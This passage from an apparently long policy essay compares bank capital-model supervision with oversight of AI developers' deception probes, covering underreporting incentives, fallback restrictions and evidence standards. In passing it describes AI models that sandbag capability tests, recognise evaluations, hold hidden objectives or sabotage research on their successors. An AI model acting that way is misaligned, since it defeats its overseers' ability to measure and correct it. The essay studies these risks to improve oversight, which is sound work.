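A wide range of answers shows that at least some are wrong, but not which ones or whether anyone was biased. Banks also have little reason to bias their answers about hypothetical portfolios, since those answers don't affect how much capital they must hold. For real loans, there is evidence of bias as well as disagreement. Leitner and Yilmaz cite work by Plosser and Santos on large American banks that had lent to the same company through a shared loan. Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities of default, and their estimates were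 worse at explaining the price of the loan.

An oversight body could run a similar exercise for probes by giving several developers the same openly available model and the same 10,000 conversations, and asking each to report what share of the model's answers were deceptive. If the body had planted 200 deceptive answers, the correct share would be 2%. Reports of 0.5% and 6% would then show how much the developers' methods differ and, unlike the Basel exercises, whether each one overestimates or underestimates deception. The result would apply only loosely to a developer's own models, because a probe must be retrained for each model and may work better on one than on another. No exercise of this kind involving several developers seems to have been published.

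### When everyone uses the same method

The simplest way to make the results consistent is to prescribe one method. If every developer trained its probe on the same examples and set the threshold in the same way, a regulator could compare the results, and no developer could choose a method because it gave a lower figure. But any flaw in the method would affect every developer's results.

Say five developers each have a 10% chance of using a probe that misses a certain style of lie. If their probes fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is

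0.1⁵ = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. If they all use the same probe, it is 1 in 10. The expected number of developers with a faulty probe is 0.5 in both cases, so no single developer is worse off on average. However, with different probes, one of the developers will almost certainly notice the problem and can warn the others.

Mariathasan and colleagues raise the same concern about banks, whose models have become more alike. Similar models capture less of what is particular to each bank and leave the whole system exposed to the risks that the models all omit. In a crisis, banks with the same model would also discover simultaneously that they had too little capital.

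Probes can share a flaw even if nobody prescribes a method. For example, most of the older probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested had apparently learned to detect disobedience instead of lying. Developers who draw on the same published data and papers may therefore get similar results because their probes share a flaw, and a regulator could mistake that agreement for confirmation.

Prescribing the test cases does less harm than prescribing the method, because developers can then use different probes, which can fail on different cases. An oversight body would have to renew the test cases regularly and keep some secret, or developers would gradually adapt their probes to them. It could also ask each developer for two results, one from a common method and one from the developer's own. The common method would make it possible to compare developers, and a large gap between a developer's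 two results would be a reason to investigate.

### How a developer could report too little

The bank studies suggest that a developer's report could be biased even if every individual choice was defensible. Imagine a probe that flags 1.5% of test conversations under the most cautious settings. The developer then picks a different layer, averages the scores across each answer instead of taking the highest, and raises the threshold slightly. If each choice lowers the share of flagged conversations by 15%, the reported figure is

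1.5% × 0.85³ ≈ 0.92%

A reviewer who looked at each choice separately might accept all three. Mariathasan and colleagues found something similar at banks, where the softer options were legal and rarely led to a penalty. Their evidence applies well to probes, except that a developer has many more options than a bank and fewer rules about them.

Choosing between versions of a model can cause the same kind of error as the competition for borrowers in Germany. A developer might train ten candidate versions, run the probe on 2,200 conversations with each, and release the one with the fewest flags. If the true rate is 2% for all ten, the measured rates will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, and the lowest will be around 1.5% on average. The published figure would then be about a quarter too low, even though the developer did nothing dishonest. Measuring the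 chosen version again on new conversations would correct this error. But if the developer chose the version partly by its probe score, training may also have weakened the link between the internal signal and the behaviour it is supposed to indicate, and repeating the same measurement would not reveal that.

The finding about equity is harder to apply to developers. A bank that is short of capital benefits immediately from reporting a low VaR. The closest equivalent for a developer is probably a release that is already late or a rival that has just launched a better model, because a bad finding would do the most damage then. If developers behave like the banks, their reports would be least reliable at those times. But a developer whose model deceives its customers would also lose business, so it has a reason to want accurate measurements, possibly a stronger one than a bank has. The strength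 of that reason depends on whether the model would harm the developer's own customers or other people.

### Measurements that nobody makes

Leitner and Yilmaz's theory applies most directly to disclosure. A developer can decide whether to look for a problem at all, and that decision depends partly on what it expects to happen after a bad result.

Here is a hypothetical case. A new internal test has a 10% chance of revealing a serious fault. Fixing the fault quietly would delay the release and cost $20 million. Leaving it in place would cost the developer $30 million on average in later incidents. The expected benefit of running the test is

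0.10 × ($30 million − $20 million) = $1 million

so if the test itself is cheap, the developer runs it. Now a new law requires developers to report every serious finding at once and to stop the release until officials have reviewed it, which raises the cost of a finding to $60 million. The benefit becomes

0.10 × ($30 million − $60 million) = −$3 million

and the developer is better off not knowing. The law was supposed to give officials more information, but they get none, and the fault stays in the model. If incidents would cost the developer $90 million instead of $30 million, it would run the test under either rule. This matches the theory's result that full monitoring is safe when a firm has a lot to gain from the information.

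Leitner and Yilmaz cite research outside banking, by Polinsky and Shavell, which shows that forcing firms to disclose what they know about a product's risks can lead them to find out less. Leitner and Yilmaz also suggest that their own model applies to drug companies seeking approval for a new medicine. They warn that punishing a firm for going ahead despite a known danger can have the same effect as closer monitoring, because the firm can avoid punishment by not looking for dangers.

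A regulator can avoid much of this by requiring every developer to run a standard set of planted-behaviour tests before release. Developers can then no longer choose not to check for the faults those tests cover. But a regulator can't require tests that nobody has invented yet. Strict disclosure duties are therefore most likely to discourage exploratory research on a model's internals, which is where much of the progress in measurement has to come from.

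A log of every measurement would help auditors find omitted results, but a cautious lawyer might advise researchers to run fewer experiments if officials would read every failed one. As a compromise, the complete log could start when a developer begins testing a release candidate with a method it intends to cite. Earlier research would be logged only if it revealed a serious danger. A developer could exploit this by trying its probes informally before the log starts, so the oversight body would still need new test cases of its own.

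### What nobody has measured at AI developers

There is no direct evidence that AI developers bias their internal safety measurements in their own favor or avoid making them. No published study has compared these measurements with how much a developer had to gain from a good result. The bank studies show what firms with similar incentives did, but banks worked under a formula that directly lowered their capital requirements when they reported lower risk, and no AI developer has an incentive that precise.

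Anthropic and OpenAI have both published findings that reflect badly on their own models, but Anthropic's public report on research speed left out its central estimate. Published results alone can't show whether developers' reports are biased, because that depends on what developers leave out.

Researchers could adapt the bank studies if developers cooperated. Copying the work on VaR exceptions would take six developers with four major releases a year each about twenty years to produce as many observations as Begley and colleagues had, and there is no agreed way to count an exception. The German design is more promising. Two teams inside a company could measure the same model on the same day, with only one team's result counting towards the release decision. If that team consistently reported fewer problems, differences between models could not explain it. The company would assign the teams'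 roles at random for each property they measured, to rule out differences in skill. With thirty or forty properties, a single release might be enough to detect a large bias.

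## Penalties, withdrawal of approval and fallback rules

Banks that were short of capital tended to report less risk than they had, so supervisors need a way to respond when a bank's risk estimates turn out to be too low. The Basel rules provide several, from a somewhat higher capital requirement to withdrawal of approval to use the internal model.

### Higher multipliers and disqualified desks

A bank with too many exceptions first faces a higher multiplier. The 1996 rules multiplied VaR by at least three. The current rules start at 1.50, but they apply the multiplier to expected shortfall, which is the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days and which banks must calculate for a period of market stress. The main part of the requirement is the higher of the latest daily figure and the multiplier times the average of the last 60 days. For a bank whose expected shortfall stays at $200 million,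 the Basel Committee's multipliers give these results:

| Exceptions in the past year | Multiplier | Capital requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 1.50 | $300 million |
| 5 | 1.70 | $340 million |
| 6 | 1.76 | $352 million |
| 7 | 1.83 | $366 million |
| 8 | 1.88 | $376 million |
| 9 | 1.92 | $384 million |
| 10 or more | 2.00 | $400 million |

Going from four exceptions to ten raises this bank's capital requirement by $100 million, or a third. The fifth exception alone accounts for $40 million. Large banks do reach five exceptions, as Barclays did in 2025, according to a headline that Risk.net ran beside *NatWest gets VAR model approval as transition from Libor continues*.

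The higher multipliers mostly correct the bank's error and add little punishment. Five exceptions in 250 days is a rate of 2%. Under a bell curve, losses exceed 2.05 standard deviations on 2% of days and 2.33 on 1% of days, so restoring the intended coverage takes a multiplier of

1.50 × 2.33 / 2.05 ≈ 1.70

The same calculation for ten exceptions, a rate of 4%, gives 2.00.

A bank that deliberately understates its risk therefore loses little if the backtest exposes it. Suppose the bank reports an expected shortfall of $160 million instead of $200 million, and its VaR is also a fifth too low. It should have about eight exceptions a year, which raises its multiplier to 1.88 and its requirement to $301 million, almost exactly what an honest bank would need. In about one year in ten it will have no more than four exceptions and need only $240 million. If the days are independent, its requirement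 is on average about 4% lower than an honest bank's. The backtest multiplier alone can't deter understatement, so deterrence has to come from the supervisor's powers to raise the multiplier further for poor risk management and to forbid a bank in the red zone to use its model.

One exemption in the backtest would be worth copying for AI because it would give developers a reason to admit what their probes can't do. Some risk factors have too little price data for a bank to model, and the bank holds separate capital for them. If such a factor causes an exception and the separate capital exceeds the loss, the bank may leave the exception out of its count unless the supervisor objects. Similarly, a developer could declare in advance that its probe is unreliable in certain languages and have people review conversations in those languages. A lie that the probe missed in those conversations would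 not count against the developer.

A trading desk loses approval to use its model if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 1% level or fails the attribution test. The desk in the earlier example, which needed $60 million of capital under the internal model and $100 million under the standardised approach, would then need another $40 million. A desk in the amber attribution zone can keep using its model, but the bank faces a capital surcharge. If all of the bank's approved desks were amber, the surcharge would be half of the gap between the standardised and the modelled requirement.

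A bank loses its right to use internal models entirely if the desks that still qualify account for less than 10% of its capital requirement for market risk. The bank checks this every quarter. Because the rule is automatic, no official has to decide to confront a large bank. The supervisor can also disallow a model outright if it finds severe problems with the model's basic integrity.

### The model that ANZ stopped using

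A case from New Zealand shows how withdrawal of approval works. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand had allowed ANZ, the country's largest bank, to use an approved model to calculate its capital for operational risk, which covers losses from failed processes, people or systems, including legal costs. In December 2014, ANZ stopped running the model without asking the regulator. It kept the model's last result and increased it each year as the business grew, according to ANZ's *Operational Risk Capital non-compliance* (2019).

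ANZ's directors did not notice the breach. For more than four years, they kept signing twice-yearly public statements that the bank had complied with its conditions of registration. The Reserve Bank did not find the breach either, but it had encouraged ANZ to review how directors reached their conclusions, and that review uncovered it in April 2019.

The following month the regulator revoked ANZ's permission to model operational risk, citing a "persistent failure in its controls and attestation process". According to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Reserve Bank censures ANZ* (2019), the move to the standardised approach raised the bank's minimum capital for operational risk by around 60%, to NZ$760 million. ANZ put the increase at NZ$277 million, about 2% of its total capital. The increase lowered the bank's core capital ratio by 0.4 percentage points.

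The Reserve Bank of New Zealand also made ANZ commission an outside review. Deloitte's *Section 95* (2019) found no evidence that anyone had meant to deceive. Staff believed that the Reserve Bank had approved the new method, and their colleagues accepted verbal assurances instead of asking for documents. Annual audits of the registration conditions missed the breach, as did a 2018 audit of compliance with the capital rules. The directors relied partly on managers who stated only that nothing had come to their attention, which they could say without having checked. The Reserve Bank had historically not inspected banks on site, so these internal checks were the main safeguard.

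An AI developer could make the same mistake by publishing an old model's probe result, perhaps slightly adjusted, as the result for its successor. An oversight body that compared fingerprints of the measured and deployed weights would immediately see that they differed. A signed statement from the developer's board would probably be no more reliable than the ones ANZ's directors signed.

Deloitte's second review found more problems. ANZ was still using 17 out of 33 unapproved models for lending to large customers, as the NZ Herald reported. The regulator took a softer approach this time. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand (2020) said it would work with ANZ to fix the problems, and called the bank sound and well capitalised. A later review (Reserve Bank of New Zealand, 2022) concluded that ANZ had taken appropriate steps to fix the failings in its directors' statements.

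The regulator may have treated ANZ's credit models differently from its operational risk model because withdrawing the credit models could have been a serious shock to the bank. The regulator was already proposing to move every bank to a standardised formula for operational risk, so revoking ANZ's model only brought that change forward. Credit models save banks much more capital. The NZ Herald noted that for each $100 of mortgage lending, ANZ needed only slightly more than half as much capital as Kiwibank, which had no internal models.

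### Fines and the rarity of withdrawal

In 2004, Australia's bank regulator, APRA, withdrew its approval of National Australia Bank's market-risk model after a scandal over the bank's currency-options trading. One reason was the bank's inaccurate value-at-risk figures for its currency options, according to *NAB releases Apra report*. The bank had to use the regulator's standard method and raise its capital ratio from 9.7% to 10%, which required about A$0.7 billion. Money Management reported that the bank regained the use of its model on 1 January 2007, almost three years after the withdrawal.

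The European Central Bank has recently imposed fines in several cases that involved internal models:

| Bank | What it did | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| BofA Securities Europe | Used its market-risk model for options it knew the approval did not cover | €6.2 million |
| Banque Internationale à Luxembourg | Intentionally did not apply its approved models to loans in default | €3.255 million |
| Belfius | Missed a deadline to put new credit models into use | €6.94 million |
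| Three SEB banks in the Baltics | Took 26 months without adding a required safety margin to some estimates | €1.24 million in total |

The case against BofA Securities Europe is the closest to a misused probe, because the bank applied an approved model outside its domain. The ECB (2026) found that the bank reported too little market risk for six reporting periods in a row. Whether a fine like this deters anyone depends on how much the bank saved. If the periods were quarters and capital cost the bank 8 percentage points a year more than borrowing, the fine would equal the saving on about €52 million of missing capital, and a bank with a larger shortfall would have saved more than it paid.

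Banque Internationale à Luxembourg overstated its capital for three quarters. The ECB (2026) classified the breach as "severe", the middle grade on its scale of five. The SEB banks missed the requirement even though the ECB had given them more time, according to Finadium's *ECB fines SEB Baltics €1.2mn for internal models breach*. Belfius had itself asked in 2021 to replace its outdated models, according to Finadium's *ECB fines Belgian bank €6.9mn for internal models breach*.

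Nobody seems to have published a full count of withdrawals, but the ECB's earlier review produced more than 5,000 findings, and the ECB still concluded that banks could continue to use internal models. One likely reason is that supervisors have less disruptive tools. They can set a deadline, require a safety margin or impose a fine, all of which leave the model in place and give the bank a reason to improve it. Withdrawal suddenly raises the bank's capital requirement, often when the bank is already in trouble, and it may have to sell assets or cut lending to meet it. A supervisor who approved the model may also be reluctant to admit a mistake. The ANZ and National Australia Bank withdrawals each concerned a limited part of the bank's business, which fits the idea that supervisors withdraw models mainly when the bank can absorb the effect, though two cases are weak evidence.

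### The standardised approach and the output floor

Supervisors can withdraw approval of a bank's model only because the bank has another way to calculate its capital requirement. Under the standardised approach for market risk, the regulator specifies how far each kind of price might move and how closely different prices move together, and the bank applies these figures to its positions. The bank still uses its own pricing systems to work out how sensitive those positions are to price changes. For operational risk, the formula depends mostly on the bank's volume of business. The results may be crude, but they let the bank keep trading and lending when it loses approval for its model.

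The output floor uses the same formula to limit what any internal model can save. A bank adds up its risk-weighted assets with its models and again with the standardised approaches, and then uses

risk-weighted assets = the higher of the modelled total and 72.5% of the standardised total

If the standardised total is €100 billion and the models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. At a capital ratio of 8%, it needs €5.8 billion instead of €4.8 billion. Once the floor applies, the bank gains nothing by lowering its modelled figure further.

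Because the floor applies to the total, it can miss an error in one portfolio. Suppose a bank has two portfolios with a standardised figure of €50 billion each. Its models give €20 billion for one and €55 billion for the other. The total is €75 billion, so the floor doesn't raise it, even though the first figure is only 40% of the standardised one. The floor also weakens the reward for good risk management, since a bank that actually has €60 billion of risk gets no credit for the last €12.5 billion of the reduction.

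For AI developers, the equivalent would be a minimum set of safeguards that they had to keep regardless of their probe results. That minimum would be harder to set than one calculated by multiplying by 0.725, because safeguards don't add up to a single number.

### The retreat from internal models

Since the financial crisis, regulators have reduced the role of internal models. The international Basel III reforms ended their use for operational risk and for the risk that a derivative loses value because the counterparty becomes less creditworthy. The reforms also limited some inputs to credit models and introduced the current output floor, as JD Supra summarises.

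American regulators want to go further. In March 2026 the three federal banking agencies proposed a single method for banks with at least $700 billion in assets. The law firm Orrick (2026) says the proposal would eliminate the current "advanced approaches", under which these banks use internal models for credit and operational risk. Banks could still model market risk, but only with approval and only for desks whose models were robust enough, according to Simpson Thacher (2026), another law firm. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) calls the standardised approach for market risk "a credible fallback approach". Unlike the European and British rules, the American proposal does not apply the output floor to modelled market risk (Forvis Mazars, *Basel III*).

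The rules are not yet final. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected the Fed to vote on them by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*).

The models the agencies chose to keep are the ones outsiders can check most easily. A market-risk model makes about 250 forecasts a year that a supervisor can compare with results. Checking a default model takes years of data, including at least one recession, and the largest operational losses may come only once in decades. Ease of checking may not have been the agencies' main reason, since they also wanted to simplify the rules. In how easily it can be checked, a probe for lies about tool results resembles a market-risk model, while a claim that an AI model has no hidden objective resembles an operational-risk model.

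Some banks have voluntarily given up their market-risk models. UBS chose the standardised approach when Switzerland revised its rules, according to *UBS takes standardised approach for FRTB*, and *Party's over as more banks drop internal models for market risk* reports that at least three systemically important European banks intended to do the same. Apparently the capital savings no longer justified the work of getting approval. The Bank of England's *CP9/26* (2026) opened a consultation in June on adjusting the rules, and Pithia and Lagan, in *FRTB regulation*, say that one aim is to encourage more banks to use models. One proposed change would extend the monitoring period for the attribution test to three years. AI oversight could have the same problem. If the conditions for activation-based evidence are too demanding, developers will accept the fallback and stop offering such evidence.

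### The case against simple formulas

Banks object that standardised formulas misstate risk. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade association for the derivatives market, studied the American proposal with input from the eight American banks that regulators class as systemically important worldwide. ISDA's *Basel III Endgame Trading and Capital Markets Impact 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the proposal would raise these banks' capital for market risk by about 89% if they used only the standardised approach, but by about 30% if they used the mix of models and formulas that reflects their current approvals. The standardised approach alone would therefore require about 45% more capital than the mix for the same positions. ISDA represents firms that would have to hold the extra capital, and the gap alone doesn't show whether the formula overstates risk or the models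 understate it.

Hedging shows what the dispute is about. A bank holds a bond position whose value has a standard deviation of $10 million and an opposite position of the same size in a similar bond. If c is the correlation between the two bonds, the standard deviation of the combined position is

$10 million × √(2 × (1 − c))

With a correlation of 0.98, as the bank's data might show, the measured risk of a sensible hedge is $2 million. The formula's prescribed correlation of 0.90 more than doubles that to $4.5 million. But if the correlation does fall to 0.90 in a crisis, the higher figure is correct and the bank's model will have understated the risk.

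Banks can also get around simple formulas. For banks outside the largest group, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies propose a single risk weight of 95% for all corporate loans. At a capital ratio of 8%, a $100 million loan then needs $7.6 million of capital, whoever the borrower is. If a loan to a safe company earns $0.8 million a year after expected losses and a loan to a risky one earns $1.2 million, the returns on capital are 10.5% and 15.8%. The bank therefore has a reason to choose the risky borrower, even though every figure it reports is accurate. The first Basel accord drew the same criticism in 1988. For the largest banks, the agencies would vary the requirement with the borrower's creditworthiness, which makes the formula more accurate but also more complicated.

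These objections justify keeping models that outsiders can check, but they are a weaker argument for keeping models that nobody can check. An uncheckable model can misstate risk just as badly, and the bank decides whether the error overstates or understates it.

### What an AI oversight body could fall back on

An oversight body that rejects a developer's probe result has no formula that says how safe the model is. It would have to restrict what the developer does or ask for other evidence. The main options compare as follows:

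| Fallback | Cost to the developer | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted deployment | Revenue from the affected customers or features | Hours or days | Does not reach copies of the model outside the developer's control |
| Stricter behavioural tests | Staff time and a delayed release | Weeks | The model may recognise the tests |
| Limits tied to capability | Fairly predictable, because developers know the limits in advance | Immediate, if the capability tests are complete | Models can hide abilities, and developers can aim just below a limit |
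| Halt | All revenue from the model | Hours | The oversight body may not dare to order it |

The credibility of a penalty can matter more than its severity. Suppose a model earns $40 million a day, so a 30-day halt would cost the developer $1.2 billion. If the developer sees a 5% chance that the oversight body would order the halt, its expected loss is $60 million. Restricting the model's riskiest features for 30 days might cost only $12 million a day, or $360 million, but if the developer sees a 60% chance of that order, its expected loss is $216 million. A body that can only order a halt will probably accept weak evidence rather than order one, much as bank supervisors seldom withdraw approval for models a bank depends on.

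Restricted deployment could mean removing the model's access to the open internet, requiring a person to approve its consequential actions, or limiting it to vetted customers. Anthropic already offers one model with different safeguards, as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The oversight body could adjust the restrictions to the evidence, much as the multiplier rises with exceptions. The restrictions would have to cover the developer's own use too, because a model with a hidden objective could do the most damage while writing code for its successor.

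Stricter behavioural tests are the cheapest fallback when activation-based evidence fails, but regulators want that evidence partly because models can recognise tests. Of the fallbacks, more tests are the most exposed to this problem, so it makes little sense to rely on them. They can still be enough when the fault is clearly in the probe, such as after a small fine-tuning run, and the claim is about ordinary behaviour. They are not enough for claims about hidden objectives.

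Limits tied to capability come closest to the standardised approach. The oversight body would publish a schedule of limits in advance. For example, any model that can break into a well-defended computer network would need isolated servers and human approval for certain actions, regardless of its probe results. Such a rule is practical because a model's capabilities are easier to test than its aims. It has the usual faults of a simple formula, since it would treat trustworthy and treacherous models alike and give developers a reason to stay just under the threshold. A model might also sandbag, deliberately performing below its ability on the tests. In the auditing game run mainly by AISI researchers, training a sandbagging model on a single correct example restored its full performance, so the capability tests should include some fine-tuning.

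A halt does much less damage if the developer can switch customers back to the previous approved version. Customers keep a working service, and the developer loses only the new version's advantages over the old one. This would be the closest equivalent to a bank that loses approval for its internal model but opens as usual the next day. The developer would have to keep the old version ready and its approval current. Switching back also fails if the old version has the same fault, which is plausible when both versions come from similar training data.

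The choice should depend on what went wrong. A probe that misses too many planted lies no longer provides evidence about the model, but its failure doesn't show that the model is dangerous. The sensible response is to return to the previous version or apply the capability limits until the developer has a working measurement. If a reliable probe flags real deception, that is a reason for tighter restrictions. If the developer hid an unfavourable result, the oversight body can no longer trust its other results, and a halt becomes easier to justify. The body should publish whatever schedule it adopts before the first case, when nobody knows which company it will hurt.

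### Capital against misalignment

Regulators could copy the banking rules more literally by making AI developers hold capital in proportion to the risk that their models are misaligned. Developers would then pay for risk before anything goes wrong. Investors would see that a less trustworthy model needs more funding, and managers would have a financial reason to pay for alignment research. Liability after an accident is a weaker incentive if the damage exceeds everything the developer owns.

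Capital would not protect the public from an AI developer's failures in the way it protects a bank's depositors. A bank's losses reduce the value of its own assets, and its shareholders absorb them before depositors do. A misaligned model would mostly harm other people, and the developer's capital would help them only if a court or a law made the developer pay. Banks also don't have to set their capital aside. AI developers have already raised a great deal of money from shareholders, so a developer could meet a bank-style requirement without changing anything and then spend the money on chips. To help after an accident, the rule would have to require insurance or safe assets that the developer cannot spend.

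Calculating the amount of capital is harder still. Suppose the worst plausible accident would cost $1 trillion, and a regulator wants enough capital to cover losses in all but the worst 0.1% of years. The required capital is zero if the accident's annual probability is 0.09%, but $1 trillion if it is 0.11%. No available test can distinguish between the two. Banks had a similar problem with rare operational losses, and the Basel Committee ended the use of internal models for those losses.

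A simpler rule could set the reserve as a percentage of each model's revenue, with a higher percentage for models that are more capable or harder to verify. Regulators could calculate this easily, but a model that a developer uses only internally earns no revenue, so it would need no reserve even though it could be the developer's most dangerous model. The rule would also favour rich companies, which can raise the money more cheaply than small ones.

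If probe results determined the percentage of revenue a developer had to reserve, the requirement would also give AI developers a financial incentive they do not yet have to produce clean results. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue has to reserve 20% of it, or 10% if its probes find no deception. A clean result would free $5 billion. The banks that understated their risk were directly rewarded for lower figures in the same way, and oversight bodies would be offering AI developers this reward before they could reliably check the measurements.

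Reserves make more sense for small, frequent harms. If a company's agents complete ten million tasks a day and one in a million causes $5,000 of damage, the expected cost is $50,000 a day, or about $18 million a year. A regulator could tell from claims within months whether the estimate was too low, and raise the reserve as it raises a bank's multiplier. The calculation uses recorded damage, so it doesn't need evidence from the model's activations. For catastrophic misalignment, regulators would do better to focus on restricting what the model may do, because restrictions can prevent harm that no reserve could pay for.

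## How much weight regulators should give the evidence

Restrictions on a model cost its developer money, so a regulator has to decide what evidence is good enough to lift them. The banking rules suggest an argument for letting activation-based evidence count:

1. Measurements of a model's activations carry information that its behaviour does not.
2. Outsiders can check these measurements.
3. Errors come to light in time to prevent serious harm.
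4. A developer whose measurement fails faces consequences.
5. Therefore, regulators should accept these measurements as evidence of safety.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. The measurements are pointless if they add no information, and without outside checks a developer could report whatever it liked. If errors stay hidden or carry no penalty, the developer has little reason to get the measurements right.

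### How well the premises hold

There is some direct evidence that activations carry information that a model's answer does not. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study of reasoning models in which a probe tracked the intention to refuse a request. The intention dropped sharply during the reasoning, before the model answered. Someone who saw only the answer would know that the model had complied, but not that it had been about to refuse.

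The main objection to relying on this evidence is that simpler methods often do as well. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) want research on model internals to succeed, but they complain in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that many papers never compare their methods with alternatives. On AxBench, a benchmark that does make this comparison, prompting and fine-tuning often steered models better than tools that work on the internals. A defender can reasonably reply that activations only need to help where the transcript doesn't settle the question. But in the experiments with models that hid a goal, the models' output probabilities did about as well as the probe. A developer should therefore have to show for each claim that its probe beats the simpler methods.

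Orgad and colleagues also argue that alignment "cannot be fully established without interpretability", because alignment concerns what a model is trying to achieve. If they are right, behavioural tests are not enough, but today's probes may still not supply what is missing.

At present, outsiders mostly cannot check developers' internal measurements. Most methods need a model's weights and activations, so researchers study open models, although much of the concern is about closed ones. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR received developers' most capable internal models with their raw reasoning, but the developers decided which non-public information METR could disclose. These obstacles are largely contractual, and a regulator could remove many of them by counting only results that an outsider has been able to rerun.

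People find errors only if they look for them, even where outcomes are easy to observe. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, of which only 62 (9%) had a planned study of their performance after release. Hidden objectives are much harder to detect, since the first clear sign of one may be an accident. Tests on models with deliberately planted behaviours can expose a bad measurement earlier, but nobody knows how closely planted faults resemble natural ones, and better access to the model would not solve that problem.

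Bank supervisors rarely use their strongest powers, and an AI regulator might be even more timid when a company's product is very popular. However, the most dependable penalties in banking are moderate and automatic, such as the multiplier that rises with each exception. Konrad and colleagues propose that each deployment have written thresholds for withdrawal, a named person who decides, and a record of how long action takes after a breach. This would answer much of the objection that regulators may not act, but it requires a law or at least a binding contract.

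The argument therefore works much better for some claims than for others:

| Premise | Bank's VaR | Probe for lies about tool results | Claim of no hidden objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra information | Yes, because past losses do not reveal the risk of today's positions | Depends on the model and task | In some experiments |
| Outside checks | Yes, by law | Possible, but developers seldom allow them | Only with planted objectives |
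| Errors found in time | Usually within a year, except for rare losses | Fairly soon, if someone looks | Perhaps only after an accident |
| Consequences | Yes, mostly mild ones | Few so far | Few so far |

### Waiting for firmer science

One response is that activation-based evidence should not count until the methods are more reliable. Seth and Sankarapu disagree with this view, which they describe as a concern that regulators would waste effort on tools that do not yet work on large models.

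Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that regulators cannot certify a model's safety before release without major breakthroughs in understanding how models work. They contrast models with cars. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand a slower one, because engineers understand what causes the damage. Nobody has a comparable theory of which other situations a model's test result applies to.

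In their experiment on behavioural tests, they wrote each of 160 dangerous requests in 20 slightly different formats and gave them to 11 models, which produced 35,200 responses. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5% between formats, and for Mixtral 8x7B by as much as 20%. The models were fairly small and are now old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones. Probes have the same kind of weakness, as shown by the ones that detected disobedience instead of lying.

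Stanovsky and colleagues would instead regulate models according to how they are used. They would require human oversight and audits of real results for high-risk uses, and clear warnings for low-risk ones. This avoids relying on evidence that nobody understands, but human oversight is hard to maintain when a model does thousands of tasks an hour.

A regulator that takes this position also has to say what evidence would be firm enough, or it could wait forever. It might require that a method find unfamiliar planted faults in several new models and outperform a monitor that reads only text. In the meantime it would depend on behavioural tests, which Stanovsky and colleagues also consider unreliable. Bank supervisors accepted imperfect models in 1996, but they could observe a bank's losses every day.

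### Supporting a safety case without deciding it

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Konrad and colleagues think that evidence from a model's internals belongs in such a case but should not decide it. They call the opposite view the open-box fallacy. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how a surgeon's brain reaches decisions, relying instead on training, monitoring of results, liability and the power to withdraw permission.

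They would require six properties of any deployment in a sensitive field:

- The authorisation covers a defined use.
- Outsiders can check the outputs.
- Someone monitors performance after release.
- A named party is responsible.
- People affected by a decision can challenge it.
- An authority can withdraw permission under rules set in advance.

Each property scores 1 if it is present and documented, and 0 if not. The overall score is the lowest of the six:

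coverage = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆)

A deployment with every property except a way to withdraw permission would average 0.83, but its coverage is 0, so it does not get authorisation. An excellent probe result cannot make up for that missing property. Even with full coverage, the authorities may only consider the deployment, and they can still refuse it.

Hidden objectives are the hardest case for this position, because inspecting a model's internals may be the only good way to find them. Konrad and colleagues accept that it is plausibly the most direct way. They reply that understanding a problem does not mean being able to fix it, and cite the inflated 53-point gap from Basu and colleagues' medical study. This reply is weak because a regulator deciding whether to allow a release only needs to detect the problem. If a probe reliably detects a hidden objective, the regulator can stop the release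 even if nobody knows how to remove it.

They also concede that internal evidence is necessary where no other signal is reliable, so in those cases its absence is enough to block a release. The defensible version of their position is therefore that a clean result alone can never justify releasing a model, but a missing or alarming one may be enough to block it.

Their examples come from medicine, credit, hiring, transport and criminal justice, where regulators can often identify the people harmed and give them a way to appeal. When a model sabotages research inside its developer's laboratory, there is no one comparable to a rejected applicant who could complain. To cover such cases, a regulator would have to treat internal use as a deployment and hold the developer responsible. The emphasis on surrounding controls still applies to internal use. Apollo Research reports a similar argument about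 frontier models, that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment, as on the model.

### Adding recomputed measurements to access agreements

Seth and Sankarapu would have regulators start using internal evidence now, but only for narrow claims and only after an outsider has recomputed it. Besides their voluntary pilot, they propose amending the law to specify what behavioural tests can and cannot establish, and to set different standards for claims about bounded abilities and claims that a property is absent. They consider behavioural tests sufficient for bias and robustness.

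This requires fewer new arrangements than the other positions. Outside evaluators already have agreements with developers, and some cover closely related questions. For example, one of the four subjects of Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI is whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about undermining the controls on itself or its successors. A probe would be an obvious addition if OpenAI agreed to provide the activations.

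The pilot's main weakness is that it is voluntary, so a developer with a bad result can decline to take part. Seth and Sankarapu also warn that most experienced evaluators are in the United States and Britain. Regulators elsewhere would have to rely on foreign organisations or train their own evaluators.

They name three developments over the next two or three years that would make them revise their view:

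- Behavioural tests routinely catch hidden objectives before release.
- Pilots find that internal evidence separates aligned from misaligned models no better than good behavioural tests do.
- Oversight bodies routinely accept records of a developer's procedures as sufficient evidence that a catastrophic risk is absent.

The pilot could at least help show whether the proposal is worth adopting, by producing evidence on whether internal measurements do better than behavioural tests. Officials can accept bad evidence, so their acceptance of procedural records is a poor criterion.

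### Measurements made by the oversight body

An oversight body could also do the measuring itself, as the government evaluators in the draft SAFE AI Act might. The Federal Reserve's stress tests of banks are a well-developed precedent. Michael Barr, now a Fed governor, recalls in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) that American officials first used stress tests in 2009, when he was at the Treasury, to restore confidence in the banks.

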